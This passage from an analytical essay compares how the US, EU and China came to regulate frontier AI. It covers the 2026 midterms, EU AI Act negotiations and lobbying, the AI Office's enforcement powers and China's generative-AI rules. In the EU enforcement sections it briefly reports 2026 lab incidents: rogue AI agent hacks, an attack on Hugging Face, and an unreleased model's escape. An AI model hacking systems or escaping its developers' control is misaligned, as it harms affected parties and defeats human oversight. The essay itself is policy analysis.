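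One House race is more informative because the national swing can't explain it. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter AI rules, opposed the sitting California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and gave $300,000 in support to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. It also reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, another candidate for Congress, who was ahead in early counting. But neither race was only about AI.

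Exit polls found that AI mattered to voters, mostly because of data centres. In the NBC poll, 56% called the issue a crucial or major factor, including 23% who called it crucial. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Lau and colleagues say it also covered AI. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

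CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most thought AI did more harm than good. This may not be independent confirmation, because the networks may be reporting the same answers. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that the polling firm SSRS surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations at once.

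Voters' dislike of data centres changed how some politicians behaved, though it did not always change how people voted. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter" of AI development. In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said that the pause existed in name only. Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had defeated two years earlier, won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres central to his campaign.

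Abbott's reversal is good evidence that electoral competition influenced him, because he changed his position while an opponent was attacking him on that issue. There's no comparable evidence for the frontier AI laws. All three were signed before the election. None restricts data centres, and a published safety framework would not help voters who are angry about their electricity bills.

The election may affect future laws more than existing ones. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If the pattern Denford and colleagues found holds, several of those states should introduce more AI bills in 2027.

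### Did legislators lead or follow?

Skocpol would not call these legislators autonomous if they were only doing what voters demanded, but voters demanded little in 2025. Although polls found that most Americans worried about AI and favoured regulation in general, few people would have chosen their state legislator based on reporting rules for frontier models. Public opinion made the laws safe to pass, but that does not mean it caused them.

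Politicians may still have acted early because they expected voters to care more later. Wiener and Bores both later ran for Congress, and Bores put AI at the centre of his campaign. But he lost in a district where his message should have been popular, so AI safety was not a reliable way to win votes. Private polls from 2023 and 2024, if either man commissioned any, would help show how much they expected to gain.

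The legislators acted before the companies did, which fits one of the predictions of state autonomy. But advocacy groups concerned about AI safety formally sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Kingdon's account fits this better than Skocpol's, because outside campaigners had a proposal, found a legislator willing to introduce it, and tried again with a milder version when the first one failed.

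Companies had the most influence once bills reached the governor. In both California and New York, the legislature passed a fairly strict bill and the governor vetoed it or insisted on a weaker one. Governors answer for the whole state's economy and tax revenue, so Lindblom would expect them to worry more about investment than legislators, who each represent one district. Newsom and Hochul may also have had honest doubts about the drafting. The best place to look for their reasons would be their offices' correspondence with developers in September 2024 and between June and December 2025.

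Among these cases, California's legislature came closest to overriding industry when it passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. The laws that succeeded are closer to what Nordlinger called persuasion, because companies came to accept duties they had once resisted and legislators dropped those that companies disliked most. Illinois's audit requirement could be a stronger case of override if large developers lobbied against it in the spring of 2026 and lost, since the same duty had already been cut from two earlier laws.

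## Do the European Union and China regulate more independently of companies?

Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so EU officials have fewer local jobs and investments to protect than a governor of California. In China, the ruling party can discipline a company in ways an American president can't. If independence from AI companies leads governments to regulate them, the EU and China should act sooner or more firmly than the United States.

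EU law is stricter as written. CSIS finds that it covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. It's harder to say whether the EU acted sooner. Its duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) applied from August 2025, five months before California's frontier law took effect. But the European Commission, the EU's executive body, couldn't enforce those duties until August 2026.

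Companies lobby EU officials too. Five American technology companies spent more than €35 million doing so in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their "intended purpose", as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains. A program for screening job applicants, for example, would have counted as high-risk. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the proposal mostly left it out. A business that built a hiring program on such a model would have been responsible for the program, even if the fault lay in the model.

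The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, drafted an article on general-purpose AI that mainly confirmed that such AI was exempt. France took the chair in January 2022 and proposed some duties that May. The Council adopted a version of them on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too soon for the release to have prompted them.

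Public attention to ChatGPT better explains what the European Parliament did next. In June 2023 it voted for duties on all "foundation models", its name for the models that products like ChatGPT run on. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, and summarise the copyrighted material used to train generative models. This fits Kingdon's account, because the attention strengthened a proposal that was already circulating.

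Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of pressure from American technology companies, followed by a late push from the American government under Joe Biden. Pressure from the American government therefore didn't begin with Trump. Even an EU official with no ties to Google may have to deal with a foreign government that wants to protect the company.

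### Why France, Germany and Italy objected

By 24 October 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for more powerful models, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). On 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for that approach to be withdrawn (IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*). The Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, later said he would have put the law's chances that day at 10% at most (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

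France, Germany and Italy then proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv (2023). Their plan would have regulated the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023).

Fortune attributes their position mainly to two local companies. Germany's Aleph Alpha had backing from SAP and Bosch and had announced a funding round of more than $500 million four days before the talks broke down. France's Mistral had opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, ran its EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

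France's change of position is good evidence that having a domestic AI company affects a government's stance on regulation. France drafted duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, before Mistral existed. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and seven months later France, under the same president, opposed binding duties. The comparison isn't perfect, because France was chairing the Council in May 2022. The chair is supposed to broker agreements, so France may have drafted text it didn't much like. By late 2023, ChatGPT had also made the technology look far more valuable.

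Mistral had power in November 2023 because ministers cared about what it might become. It was still tiny, so it had few jobs or taxes to threaten to take away. Lindblom's theory can explain this if we also count investment that governments hope for, but it then becomes harder to test because almost any start-up could qualify.

### What survived the compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the model's training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in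 Biden's order, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

| Provision | Who proposed it | Who weakened it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for general-purpose models | France as Council chair in 2022, then the Parliament | France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead | Kept, with lighter duties for most models |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | The negotiators of October 2023 | The same three countries | Kept |
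| Independent experts in testing | The Parliament | Negotiators left it out of the final law | Partly restored in the 2025 Code of Practice |
| Summary of training data | The Parliament | Open models got no exemption from it | Kept |
| Documentation duties for open models | The Parliament, as part of its duties for all foundation models | France, Germany and Italy, with Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Dropped, except for models with systemic risk |

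*Taxonomy to Regulation* attributes the exceptions for open models largely to the three governments. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also describes Macron lobbying openly for such exceptions. But it lists the German nonprofit LAION, a supporter of open models with no product to sell, among the groups that tried to influence the law.

Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies won real concessions, especially for models below the systemic-risk threshold, but the three governments had asked for self-regulation and got a statute with fines. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that the companies had "captured" the process. In a press release the same month, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other campaign groups went too far in saying that the law "largely exempted" general-purpose AI.

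Protecting Mistral as a national champion also became complicated in February 2024, when the company announced a partnership with Microsoft, one of the dominant American companies it was supposed to challenge.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are fairly general, so the EU asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet them. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. The White House Accord, by contrast, isn't backed by a statute.

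Companies tried to influence the Code as they had the Act. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that companies pressed the Commission to weaken the Code. Kroet also reports that the US mission to the EU sent a letter opposing it. In early July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining duties, but the Commission refused.

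The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its legal deadline, and guidelines on which models the law covered followed on 18 July, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The guidelines came only 15 days before companies' duties began on 2 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused.

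The Commission overrode both European and American companies on the timing of the model rules. The companies' influence on the content of the rules is harder to measure. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, which the Act doesn't require, but it allows exceptions, for example when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. We would need to compare the successive drafts with companies' comments on each to know which side gained more.

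### High-risk duties delayed, model duties enforced

In November 2025, four months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The resulting amendments, called the Omnibus, delayed most duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

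Business power can explain this contrast. The high-risk duties apply to many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while most of the developers facing the strictest model duties are foreign. Postponing the high-risk duties therefore helped far more European businesses than postponing the strictest model duties would have.

But the EU also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The Commission originally wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, which supports this explanation, though the final law set fixed dates. Business pressure and a lack of capacity both favoured a delay, so the delay alone can't show which mattered more.

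The Omnibus also made one part of the law stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. In January 2026, sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, spread on X, and the Commission opened an investigation under another law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators then added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Much as Culpepper's theory predicts, they responded firmly to a scandal the public understood, even as they were lenient about compliance dates that few voters had heard of.

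The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had fixed in 2024. The timing was therefore not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI admitted its role in the attack less than two weeks before the powers began. According to Sorainen, even the procedural rules for using the powers date from 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission.

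### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office's powers include demanding documents, accessing models to test them, and requiring developers to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

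Officials plan to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", since the companies had already been having such discussions with the office for a year.

Those discussions didn't always get officials the access they needed. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute had already tested Mythos without any legal power to demand access. Technical reputation and good relations can evidently get a government more access than a statute whose enforcement powers haven't yet taken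 effect.

The office is also short of staff for this work. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office does have some expertise that doesn't depend on the companies, because a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

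### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal discussions. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

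Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is probably right about the date, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. A company can lawfully ignore a "simple" request about some AI systems, but these requests were probably binding despite their title, because the 2024 Act lets the Commission fine a model developer for failing to answer.

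OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By late November, the office was asking how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

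It's uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption applies to the incidents, according to Constantin. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the investigation as a test of whether the Act applies. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can punish a developer for poor safety work on a released model but perhaps not for an escape by an unreleased one.

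The requests still differ clearly from Washington's response. The Federal Trade Commission had to rely on a general consumer law, whereas the European Commission had rules written for these models. The July incidents gave officials a reason to use the European Commission's existing powers soon. Skocpol's claim that crises bring existing powers into use fits these requests better than it fits the passage of the Act.

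### China's rules for generative AI

China regulated generative AI faster than the EU did. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and online censorship, published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version took effect on 15 August. An agency can issue such measures without a parliamentary vote, which explains much of the difference in speed.

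China also had earlier rules to build on, and no AI disaster had preceded them. Its measures on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Officials published draft measures on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated content, in January 2022 and signed the final text five days before ChatGPT appeared.

Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, identifies three aims behind the Chinese rules: strengthening the Communist Party's control over information, making the country technologically self-sufficient, and ensuring that AI content reflects "socialist core values". Citing the legal scholar Angela Zhang, he adds that the Cambridge Analytica scandal abroad made Chinese officials worry about how recommendation algorithms might affect political debate, and that they responded with tighter censorship instead of stronger privacy rights. In Culpepper and colleagues' experiment, the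 same scandal increased Western voters' support for regulating technology companies.

The generative AI rules became much easier for companies between the draft and the final version:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing generative AI for the public, as well as using it | No coverage of developers that don't offer services to the public in mainland China |
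| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more so |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| After a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months | Act promptly, with retraining as one option, and report to the authorities |
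| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None specific to these rules; other laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | The same |

The first changes mattered more than dropping the fines, which were trivial for a company like Alibaba. No developer could guarantee that every document in a huge training set was true. The rule on political content, which the party cared about most, remained.

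The CAC wrote the draft alone but issued the final measures with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. These bodies have their own reasons to want a strong AI industry, so the changes could reflect bargaining inside the state, lobbying by companies, or both. The ministries' internal comments would show which came first, but China doesn't publish them.

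### Rules for human-like chatbots

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Providers would have to tell people they are talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The draft also repeated the duty to uphold core socialist values, so it combined protecting users with controlling content.

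The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. In response, two of China's largest technology companies prepared to switch off products (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). These preparations are stronger evidence of a binding rule than a company's promise to follow a code.

However, California regulated companion chatbots about six months before China did, with a law that passed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It did so even though its governor had far more to fear from upsetting technology companies than the CAC did. Both governments acted after families in the United States had sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who used their chatbots. Public anger about harm to children may therefore have mattered more than insulation from companies.

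### Companies as co-regulators

Wu argues that technology companies in both the United States and China act as "co-regulators" alongside central and local governments. He rejects the usual contrast between American companies that govern themselves and Chinese companies that obey the state. Officials in both countries depend on these companies to supply the technology and to control access to it. The companies can also take advantage of local governments' wish to protect their own industries, and of differences between local rules.

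National security adds to this role. Wu describes companies in the conflict over chips as both targets and enforcers of government strategy. American export rules, for example, reduce Nvidia's sales and also require it to check who its customers are. In China, the central government sets the broad aims, and local governments can experiment with ways to meet them, often with private support.

Chinese officials do not simply give orders, but companies can help carry out a rule without deciding its purpose. A Chinese developer that screens its chatbot's answers for banned political content is doing a regulator's work, yet it has no say over whether the ban should exist. It has more influence over how accurate the screening must be, which is where the 2023 measures became more lenient.

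Under the EU's version of co-regulation, developers of the riskiest models assess their own risks and write their own safety plans, which the AI Office then reviews. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the EU for letting the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls on it to build the capacity to check them. EU and Chinese officials can therefore choose their aims freely while depending on companies to carry them out.

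Chinese officials also have stronger ties to companies than one might expect given the party's power. A fund linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. The stake gives officials influence over the company, but it also ties the state to a business it regulates. Trimberger's test is hard to apply here because it concerns officials' private ties to a ruling class, not stakes that the state holds deliberately.

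### Can insulation explain timing?

Independence from companies can't by itself explain why the EU and China changed their policies, because it stayed the same while the policies changed. EU officials were largely insulated from American AI companies both in 2021, when the Commission left general-purpose models out of its proposal, and in 2024, when the EU regulated those models. The Chinese party-state was no less powerful in July 2023 than in April, yet it relaxed its draft rules.

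Independence from companies may help explain how much the EU and China regulate and in what way. The Commission could refuse to pause the model duties partly because few European jobs depended on the companies that had to comply. The CAC could use an administrative measure to make ByteDance and Alibaba change their products. But two governments are too few to separate the effect of independence from the effects of their other differences from the United States, including the EU's long practice of regulating products and China's system of censorship.

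Changes in a government's independence from companies can explain the timing of its decisions on regulation. The clearest example is France, where Mistral's arrival between the first draft of the EU rules and the final negotiations gave the government a company to protect. Aleph Alpha's funding had a similar effect in Germany, although Berlin's earlier position is less well documented. A government that wants to stay independent of AI companies may therefore find this hardest just after it creates one.

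National champions matter because states compete. AP describes the EU as a "distant third" in the AI race, keen to catch up with the United States and China. Lancieri expects this kind of competition to push countries with similar interests towards common rules, but also to make wider agreements difficult. Competition can't easily explain the timing of the EU's decisions, because the EU was behind in AI both when it passed the Act and when it delayed part of it. How much officials worried about being behind did change, but that is hard to measure separately from the decisions it is supposed to explain.

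It does explain why the Commission wants other governments to regulate too. According to Mondaq, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", and promised to work with Canada and Britain on testing. After Trump's party lost Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. According to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times report, officials hoped a weakened president and public backlash against technology companies would make an agreement easier to reach.
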